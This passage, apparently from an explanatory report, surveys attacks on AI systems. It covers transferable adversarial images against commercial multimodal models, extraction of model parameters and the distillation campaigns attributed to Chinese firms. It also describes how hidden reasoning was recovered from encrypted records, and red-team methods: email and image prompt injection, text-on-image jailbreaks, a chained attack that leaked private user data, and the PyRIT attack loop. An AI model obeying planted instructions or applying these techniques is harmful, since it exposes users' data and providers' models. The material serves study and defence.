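The second operation compares the features of the whole picture, as in the formula, and also the features of small patches. The attack sorts the patch features into ten groups for each picture, then pairs the altered image's groups with the target picture's so that the total mismatch is small, a calculation known as optimal transport. Some groups have no good match. The cat's fur, for instance, may resemble nothing in the teapot photograph, and forcing a match would change the image in a way that works only on one encoder. Jia and colleagues therefore give poorly matched groups less weight.

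The complete attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases when tested on six commercial models with 100 pairs of pictures. Without the changes in brightness and colour, the rate fell to 67.5%, and without the patches it fell to 69.2%. Requiring every group to be paired lowered it only to 81.2%.

### Results on commercial models

In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tested the attack on five newer models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. They asked each model to describe the altered image in at most 25 words. They counted the attack as a success if the description was similar enough to the model's description of the target picture. The table compares this attack with the better of two earlier attacks on each model.

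| Target | Jia and colleagues | Better earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

The new attack succeeds in 66.7% of cases on average. Chance resemblance between the two pictures can explain very little of this. Jia and colleagues ran one of the weakest older attacks on six earlier commercial models under the same rules, and it succeeded in only 0.1% of cases.

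The attack never queried the target while preparing an image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, measured how much such queries would help. Their method covers parts of the picture with grey squares, asks a model what the picture shows, and notes which parts change the answer most when covered. It then concentrates the alterations in those parts and optimises them on eight open encoders. They ran it once with an open model, Qwen3-VL, answering the questions, and once with the commercial target answering them.

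| Who answers the 121 questions per image | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, run locally | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| The target | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Querying the target cost between $0.15 and $0.21 per image and raised the success rate by four to six percentage points. With 100 images per model, each of these differences could be due to chance, though all three were in the same direction. Queries achieved almost nothing without a good surrogate. An older method, which starts from an image made on a single CLIP encoder and refines it through queries, succeeded in at most 1% of cases with the same number of queries, 121. For this kind of attack, nearly all of the success came from the open models.

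Simple filters weaken the attack without stopping it. Jia and colleagues filtered the altered images before six earlier commercial models saw them, and the average success rate fell from 85.5% as follows:

| Filter | Success rate |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned filter | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5% |
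| DISCO, a learned filter | 58.7% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy saw a similar pattern on GPT-5 with 50 images. JPEG compression left the success rate between 90% and 96%, compared with 94% for unfiltered images, while a median filter reduced it to 64% and averaging neighbouring pixels to 56%. Microsoft's red team warned that compression can ruin a delicate adversarial example. These images are probably sturdier because they allow larger pixel changes and have to work on several encoders. Smoothing lowered the success rate more than compression in both tests, but it also blurs fine detail in ordinary pictures, such as small print. An attacker who expects a particular filter can also include it in the optimisation.

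### Are newer models harder to fool?

Ren and colleagues reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5 models resist transferred attacks better than its GPT-4.1 models. They made their adversarial examples on ALBEF, a small open model, and asked each commercial model whether a picture and a caption matched. The attack succeeded if the model answered "mismatch", which happened for 72.8% of pairs on GPT-4.1 nano and 72.4% on GPT-4.1 mini, but only 34.6% on GPT-5 nano and 49.5% on GPT-5 mini. Three older attacks also succeeded less often on the GPT-5 models, with two of them falling from over 60% to about 20%.

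The drop is real, but it may have little to do with the pictures. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 2/255 and replaces one word of the caption, with almost no restriction on the new word's meaning. If "a dog plays with a ball" becomes "a cat plays with a ball", "mismatch" is the correct answer. The word change also seems to have more effect than the pixel changes. In tests by Ren and colleagues on a version of CLIP, a standard image-only attack made with ALBEF succeeded in 8.3% of cases and a text-only attack in 29.2%. GPT-5 may therefore be less affected by the altered pixels, or just more likely to accept an odd word. Testing the models on unaltered pictures with the same edited captions would help separate the two explanations.

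An attack that changes only the picture shows no such drop. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP to make images intended to get any wrong description from a model. The images succeeded in 80.0% of cases on GPT-4o, 81.7% on the much later GPT-5.4 and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues also examined why attacks sometimes fail to transfer between models. They took the fifth of image patches that mattered most to each encoder, then divided the number of patches two encoders shared by the number that appeared in either set. The result was 0.156 for SigLIP and a large CLIP model, and 0.095 for SigLIP and a smaller CLIP model. Two random selections would give about 0.11, so the encoders relied on largely different parts of the same picture. Regions that correspond to words in a caption matched better across models, and the attack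 concentrates its changes there.

A shared component helps an attacker more than a clever choice of region. With a single CLIP encoder as the surrogate, the same attack succeeded in 55.4% of cases on LLaVA, an open model built on the same type of encoder. The rate was 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3, which use other encoders. A company that builds a product on a well-known open encoder gives attackers part of this advantage, even if the rest of the product is secret.

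Jia and colleagues offer the fairest comparison between model generations, because they tested every model on the same 1,000 pairs under the same rules. Their attack succeeded in 69.6% of cases on GPT-5.5 and in 55.7% to 61.4% on the three GPT-5.6 models. Its success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on 3.7 Flash. On OpenAI's models, the success rate of the strongest earlier attack fell proportionally more, from 45.4% on GPT-5.5 to about 32% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newer models seem somewhat harder to fool, but improvements in attacks have more than offset this.

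### How researchers judge success

A multimodal model returns a sentence rather than a label that is either right or wrong, so somebody has to decide whether "a white pot on a wooden table" counts as the teapot. Jia and colleagues, like Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, use another model to decide. The attacked model describes both the altered image and the target picture, and GPT-4o scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.

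The pass mark has a large effect. Jia and colleagues require a score of at least 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy require only 0.3. The latter also recalculated their results for the version that queries the target, using stricter marks:

| Target | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

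The 0.3 pass mark is low but may not be too generous. Three people judged 300 of the descriptions without knowing the scores, and their majority verdict agreed with the mark in 93.7% of cases. They counted 77.7% as successes, compared with 79.3% for the automatic judge. But the right mark depends on what an attacker wants. GPT-5's descriptions matched all three keywords chosen for the target picture in only 22% of cases, so an attack that has to plant particular details would succeed far less often than 97% of the time.

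The size of the permitted change matters just as much. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy succeeded in 1% of cases with an ε of 4/255, 5% with 8/255 and 70% with 16/255. On GPT-5, the rates were 26%, 82% and 97%. Zhang and colleagues' budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture, because their method allows larger changes in the regions it treats as important and smaller ones elsewhere.

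The choice of pictures can change the results. The attack by Jia and colleagues averaged 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 pairs of pictures, but 75.0% on the same models with 1,000 pairs. They had used 100 pairs per model to choose the attack's settings, which may have inflated the result of the smaller test.

Two papers can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model. Both teams tested M-Attack, a method from 2025, with an ε of 16/255. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 42.5%, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9%. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 30.9% and 81% respectively. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's lower pass mark could explain their higher rate on Gemini but not their lower rate on Claude. The teams also used different encoders, samples and wording for the request, and nobody has worked out which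 of these caused the gaps.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Permitted change | What counts as success | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Description of a chosen picture | 16/255 | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 55.7% to 81.2% on five models |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, without querying the target | Description of a chosen picture | 16/255 | Similarity of at least 0.3 | 64% to 93% on three models |
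| Zhang and colleagues | Any wrong description | 8/255 on average | A judge model finds the description wrong | 66.8% to 81.7% on three models |
| Ren and colleagues | Picture and caption no longer match | 2/255 and one word | The model answers "mismatch" | 34.6% to 72.8% on six models |

Wang and colleagues found the same problem in research on ordinary classifiers. When they ran more than a hundred published attacks under common settings, some did no better than the older methods they were supposed to improve on. Their own benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. One classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, got about 40% of the pictures wrong even under the weakest attacks, and many of those errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. Teams could settle some of these disputes by publishing their altered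 images alongside the originals, so that others could run both through the same model and score the answers the same way.

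## How much of a model can be reconstructed from its answers?

Outsiders can reconstruct a small, simple model completely from its answers. They have recovered only one layer of parameters from large language models, a tiny share of the total, but they can also train another model on a large model's answers to imitate its behaviour. Parameters, training data and behaviour can each be extracted without the others. Outsiders can use a copy to craft adversarial inputs, as happened with Proofpoint's email filter, or to avoid paying for more queries.

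### Solving for the parameters

Take again the two-pixel classifier with p(cat) = sigmoid(4a − 2b). A tester who knows the general form of the model, but none of its numbers, can write it as

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁a + w₂b + c

The left side is the log-odds, which undoes the sigmoid function. The right side has three unknowns, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant c, so three well-chosen queries are enough to find them.

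| Input (a, b) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | c = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.982 | 4 | w₁ = 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −2 |

The perturbation loop needed 20 queries to get one altered image past this classifier. A tester can reconstruct the classifier from three queries and then, with no further queries, work out every altered image that would get past it.

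The same method works for a logistic regression with any number of inputs. The model has one weight for each of its d input values plus a constant, so d + 1 queries determine all d + 1 unknowns, provided that none of the resulting equations follows from the others. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data. If each record has 100 values, 101 queries recover the model, even if a company paid to train it on a million records.

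In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used queries to copy logistic regression models trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tried. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

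The researchers also attacked live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. On Amazon's service, copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The model has 650 unknowns because each of its ten classes has a weight for each of the 64 input values, plus a constant. On BigML, a rival service, they copied two decision trees, using 1,150 queries for one and 4,013 for the other. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, so it can't be copied by solving equations. But each end point of the tree tends to have its own confidence value, so the attacker can change one input value at a time and see when the input reaches a different end point.

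A neural network's equations have no direct solution, so the attacker searches for parameters that reproduce the recorded answers, much as in ordinary training. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of realistic inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Such a copy may still have different parameters from the original, because swapping two of a network's internal units, together with their connections, changes the list of parameters without changing any answers.

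Services can make extraction harder by returning less information. Rounding the probabilities helps little in the two-pixel case, because 0.98 and 0.12 still give weights of 3.89 and −1.99, which are close enough for most purposes. Returning only labels hides more. The classifier answers "cat" whenever 2a is greater than b, and a model with weights of 8 and −4 would give exactly the same labels. An attacker who sees only labels therefore can't determine the true weights, however many queries they send, but can still copy every label. Tramèr and colleagues built label-only copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99% of inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that had access to probabilities.

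### The last layer of a language model

It is not feasible to solve for every parameter of a large language model, which has billions of them arranged in many layers. However, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the parameters of the last layer can be solved for.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next one, it first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer then turns this short list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

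scores = W × (list of h numbers)

W is a table of parameters with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. In the first LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the hidden width is between 4,096 and 8,192. Each model therefore returns 32,000 scores that depend on at most 8,192 numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

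Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of 2, so its last layer receives two numbers, s and t. It scores "cat" as s, "dog" as t and "teapot" as s + t. One prompt gives the scores (1, 2, 3) and another gives (3, 1, 4). A third gives (5, 5, 10), which is twice the first answer plus the second. However many prompts the tester tries, each new answer is a weighted sum of the first two. The tester can therefore conclude that the hidden width is 2 without ever seeing s or t.

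In a real model of width h, each new answer is independent of the earlier ones until there are h of them, and every later answer is a combination of those h. The number of independent answers is the rank of the collected scores. Rounding keeps the later answers from being exact combinations, so Carlini and colleagues measured how much each independent direction contributes and looked for the point where the contributions suddenly drop. They first tried this on open models whose width is public. For the largest version of LLaMA they measured 8,192, the correct value. For a small version of GPT-2 they measured 757 instead of 768, and found that the model was in effect using only 757 of its dimensions.

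From the collected answers, the attacker can also recover W × G, where G is an unknown invertible h-by-h matrix. The answers don't determine G because multiplying W by any such matrix and reversing the change in the layer before it would leave every answer the same.

Commercial APIs did not return a full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a word out of the answers. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They added a large bias B to a token i, which pushed it into the top five next to R, the token that was already the likeliest. Both log-probabilities contain the same unknown scaling term, which disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

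score of R − score of i = logprob of R − logprob of i + B

Each query measured four tokens in this way. To find a width of 2,048, the tester must measure slightly more than 2,048 tokens on each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes about a million queries.

With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five of its models as they stood in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

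| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the last layers of only two models, ada and babbage, checked them against the real parameters with OpenAI's help, and deleted the data. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had discovered the same leak independently, and in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

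The last layer alone is not enough to run a copy of a chatbot. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, W has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because those layers are not simple multiplications, and they knew of no immediate practical harm from extracting the last one. However, the hidden width is a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret for competitive reasons.

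OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper appeared, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues describe the changes only as similar to the defences they propose. One proposed defence is to forbid requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities, which together make the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the log-probabilities would not stop it, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, then work out the score from the bias required. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Replacing the adjustable bias with a list of forbidden words would stop the attack, but developers could no longer use small biases to steer a model's style.

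The leak also has legitimate uses. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the space in which a model's scores lie works like a signature, so a customer can use it to identify which model produced an answer or to check whether the provider has updated the model without announcing it.

### Training data in the answers

Some models store training examples as part of their parameters, so an attacker who solves for the parameters also recovers the examples. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on kernel logistic regression, which classifies an input by comparing it with the stored examples. They reconstructed recognisable images of individual digits from a model that stored 20 handwritten digits. When the model stored all 1,257 training digits, they solved for only ten examples and got images that looked like the average 3 or the average 7. No major service offered this type of model in 2016.

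Other models store no examples, but their answers can still reveal information about the people they were trained on. An earlier attack on a face recogniser searched for the picture that the model scored highest for a given name. It needed about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the model. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then searched on the copy, with equally good results. The copy had ten times as many parameters as there were queries, so the answers could not have determined the original's parameters, but the copy behaved similarly enough to expose the faces. A face found in this way is the model's best match for a name and need not correspond to any one photograph.

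Language models leak training data more directly. Training makes each passage in the data more probable, and a passage that occurs many times can become so probable that the model outputs it when a user types its opening words. If the passage contains someone's telephone number, the attacker gets the number without learning anything about the model's parameters. The tester has to find the original text to confirm the leak, because a language model can also produce a plausible number that was not in its training data.

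Fine-tuning services, which train a private version of the provider's model on examples a customer uploads, can also reveal information about the model. The service may report the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the examples. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a loss of 0.69 means a probability of 0.5. A provider that has removed log-probabilities from its chat API may therefore still be returning them through its fine-tuning service. Averaging the loss over many examples makes individual probabilities harder to recover.

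Carlini and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that an attacker who extracts the last layer before and after fine-tuning could see whether it has changed, and so learn which parts of the model the provider retrains. They cite earlier work on companies that put a private last layer on top of a public model. Recovering that layer gives the attacker the entire model, because the rest is already public.

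### Copying behaviour by distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student learns to give similar answers but has its own design and parameters. Papernot's team did this in 2017 with a model that classified handwritten digits and returned a single label for each. A language model can give a whole worked solution, from which a student can learn much more than from a label.

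Distillation is legal, and companies regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how little data a project can need. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

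The dispute is about covert distillation on a much larger scale. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Many requests went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide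 customers' locations.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 models and model versions that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. For Moonshot, the agencies list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers for download, so Moonshot did not need a proxy to get its answers.

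### The volumes that Anthropic disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it told two US senators that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

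The September figures, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), are far higher. They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table shows daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
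| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying recorded Claude conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax of setting up its own reseller through a shell company. Five companies appear in both Anthropic's report and the US agencies' advisory. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's report.

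These counts measure traffic, and the amount of training data collected could be smaller or larger. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it already had. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. But conversations that SenseTime bought from a vendor would look like ordinary users' traffic. The Alibaba figures from June and September cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

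Outsiders cannot check the attributions, which are based on internet addresses, payment details and other account records that only Anthropic and its partners hold. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

The relayed requests exposed data about people who had no part in the dispute. The requests included passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage that one user had asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations to Claude, including the names and contact details of hundreds of people. The companies leaked this data by forwarding it, and none of it came from Claude's parameters or training data.

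### How much does distillation explain?

US officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much of China's progress in AI comes from distillation. NSA, CISA and the FBI call it the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's commerce ministry called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*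 (2026).

The companies paid for Claude's answers and evaded bans to get them, which is good evidence that the answers were useful. But the disclosed volumes do not show how good the Chinese models would have been without them. A student model also needs a capable base model and a great deal of computing power before a teacher's answers can help it, and AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. It is plausible that distillation made a substantial difference, but the public evidence does not establish that it was the main cause of the Chinese models' performance.

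Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports Anthropic's tests of how well student models do with and without the full reasoning. Students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. Those trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, which is 8.6 percentage points lower but still a good score. The comparison does not separate what the students learned from Claude and what they could already do.

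### How providers changed what they return

Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted record, which the customer's program sends back to continue the conversation. The encryption did not always keep the reasoning secret. The software developer Simon Willison described an August 2026 paper whose researchers found that all the models in a provider's family used the same encryption key. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model in the same family and got the weaker one to write it out. The attack stopped working after they reported it to the providers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also recovered hidden reasoning by reusing such records in new conversations.

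Anthropic responded with preserved thinking, a feature that stops customers from editing the earlier conversation around a piece of reasoning. It first applied only to API accounts created after 31 August 2026, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers all accounts, according to Anthropic's support pages. Some developers who had legitimate reasons to edit this context had to change their software. Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for and block attempts to extract reasoning. They wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Since 24 September, customers have had to pay for certain blocked requests. Anthropic supports these measures with tighter usage limits and identity checks.

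NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If a provider suspects a customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. It has also turned away paying customers who wanted trillions of tokens. The estimate covers Anthropic's own platform, and distillers can go elsewhere. Zhipu's staff first tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable but gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

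## How are chatbots and AI agents tested through their public interfaces?

Testers attack chatbots and agents mostly with ordinary language. An agent is a language model with tools that let it send messages, buy things or run programs. Testers type requests, upload pictures, or plant instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read, then check what the system writes or does. In two large public competitions, participants got past the safeguards of every model they were given. The newest models resist most single attempts, but an attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed.

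### Microsoft's threat model

Microsoft's red team has published a detailed account of how a company does this work. Bullwinkel and colleagues break each attack down into five components:

- *System*: the model or complete product under test.
- *Actor*: the person the team imitates.
- *Techniques*: what the actor does, labelled where possible with entries from ATT&CK and ATLAS.
- *Weakness*: the flaw that lets the techniques work.
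- *Impact*: the harm that follows.

Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer, who sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant reads the scammer's message and includes the link in its answer. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from text they are only supposed to process. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or send the user's data to the scammer.

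The company could intervene in this chain by screening incoming messages, training the model to ignore instructions inside them, or stopping the assistant from displaying links. Microsoft's red team only identifies the risk, and the product's developers choose and build the fix.

A red team can also play an ordinary user rather than an attacker. In some operations, the team played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, it asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it is given to an innocent user than when it is given to someone who tricked the system.

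The team starts its planning with the impact, although it comes last in the list, and works backwards to the ways an actor could cause it. A model that helps novelists needs different tests from the same model summarising patients' records. The choice of tests also depends on the model's abilities. A small model may not be able to decode an instruction written in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded instructions would waste time. Among Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed users' instructions better, which may also have made their safety training easier to override with instructions.

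### Why simple attacks often work

In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts an image and a text prompt. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the team wrote the instructions on the image. The instructions were legible to anyone, unlike the faint pixel changes that are developed on open models and also work on commercial ones. Microsoft attributes the failure to insufficient safety training.

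Another operation targeted an AI application's supporting software rather than its model. The application processed video with an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. A known flaw in that version let attackers make the server send requests for them. The team scanned the application's services, uploaded a specially prepared video file and checked the API's responses for details of internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

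A third operation combined several weaknesses to reach private data:

1. The team used prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal Python functions the system had.
2. It planted instructions in material the model would read, which led the model to write a script that called those functions.
3. It ran the script and extracted private user data.

The team wrote all the prompts by hand. The data leaked because the system could run the model's output as code with access to private information. An attack on the model alone would have produced a bad answer at most.

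Bullwinkel and colleagues prefer such methods to gradients for several reasons. Calculating gradients takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which few commercial services allow. The model is also only one part of a product, so an input optimised against it may not work on the whole system. They add that handwritten jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, circulate much more widely on internet forums than computer-optimised ones. This matches what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers.

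They argue persuasively for where to start, but they publish no success rates and no side-by-side test of the two approaches. An attacker without access to the model can also calculate gradients on a free surrogate and transfer the result. A picture that makes a model describe a cat as a teapot doesn't by itself expose anyone's private data, because the attacker also needs a weakness in the surrounding system to extract it.

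### PyRIT, a loop for sentences

Microsoft built PyRIT, a free tool for testing language models, because testing more than 100 products by hand was impractical. It works roughly like a perturbation loop for image classifiers. A generator writes or rewrites a prompt, the target responds, and a scorer checks whether the response achieved the tester's goal. An automated strategy can then use the result to choose the next prompt.

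Suppose a shop has told its chatbot not to reveal a discount code before a sale. A tester could run the following loop:

1. The generator, usually another language model, writes a message asking about the sale.
2. A converter may translate the message or change its format.
3. The chatbot answers.
4. The scorer checks whether the answer contains the code.
5. If it doesn't, the generator uses the answer to write a different message, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

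An image classifier's confidence score shows whether a tiny change to the image helped the attack. A chatbot's refusal contains no such number, so the scorer has to judge the text and assign one. In the shop example, the scorer can just search the reply for the code, but bad medical advice can't be detected by a simple search.

Language models also give different answers to the same prompt, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the next time. If a prompt causes a failure once in 20 attempts on average, a tester who sends it once has a 5% chance of seeing the failure. Sending it 50 times raises the chance of seeing at least one failure to 92%. Testers can use PyRIT to automate the repetition.

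Automatic scoring introduces errors, especially when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A scorer that catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers will flag about 30, including 20 false alarms. Someone has to read the flagged answers before the team reports a success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models work well as scorers for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less well for questions about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, for which the researchers relied on specialists.

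Red teams also need people to decide what to look for. A phrase that is harmless in one culture may be a threat in another, and a tool built around English may miss it. When the team tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the model's refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language Microsoft had used in the later stage of training. The team doesn't know whether this holds for languages with less training data. Human testers must also judge how an answer would affect a distressed reader, and the work can expose them to so much disturbing material that Microsoft recommends mental-health support for them.

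Testers can download existing attacks instead of generating their own. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) provides 47,524 attacks that each combine a picture with a prompt, covering 7,826 harmful goals, from fraud to privacy violations. The researchers made the attacks on six open models, then tried them on six commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They scored the results with a publicly available classifier, partly because recent models often give evasive or only partly harmful answers that are hard to judge. Reusing a collection like this saves smaller teams a great deal of computing, but it is benchmarking rather than red teaming.

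### Pictures that change when a service shrinks them

Many services shrink large images before the model receives them. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the security company Trail of Bits (2025) exploited this step by preparing images that looked harmless at full size but displayed written instructions once shrunk.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. Suppose a service keeps one pixel from every 4 by 4 block, about 6% of the total, so that a 400 by 400 image becomes 100 by 100. Someone could write the word "teapot" using only those pixels and fill the others with a photograph of a cat. A person would see a cat with scattered dots, while the model would receive only the word.

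Trail of Bits compares this to sampling a patterned ribbon at regular intervals as it moves past. If the pattern changes faster than the samples are taken, the samples can form a completely different pattern.

Most services use more elaborate methods. Bicubic interpolation, for instance, calculates each new pixel from the 16 old pixels around it, giving some more weight than others. Trail of Bits chose pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels there. When the pictures were shrunk, the dark background turned red and the hidden letters stood out in black. The company released Anamorpher, its tool for making such pictures, as open source.

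The attack works only if the picture suits the method the service uses to shrink images, and services do not publish their methods. Trail of Bits therefore sent test images with checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges. Each method distorts these patterns differently, so the researchers could usually identify which one a service used. They learned nothing about the model's parameters, which they didn't need because the model read the instructions correctly.

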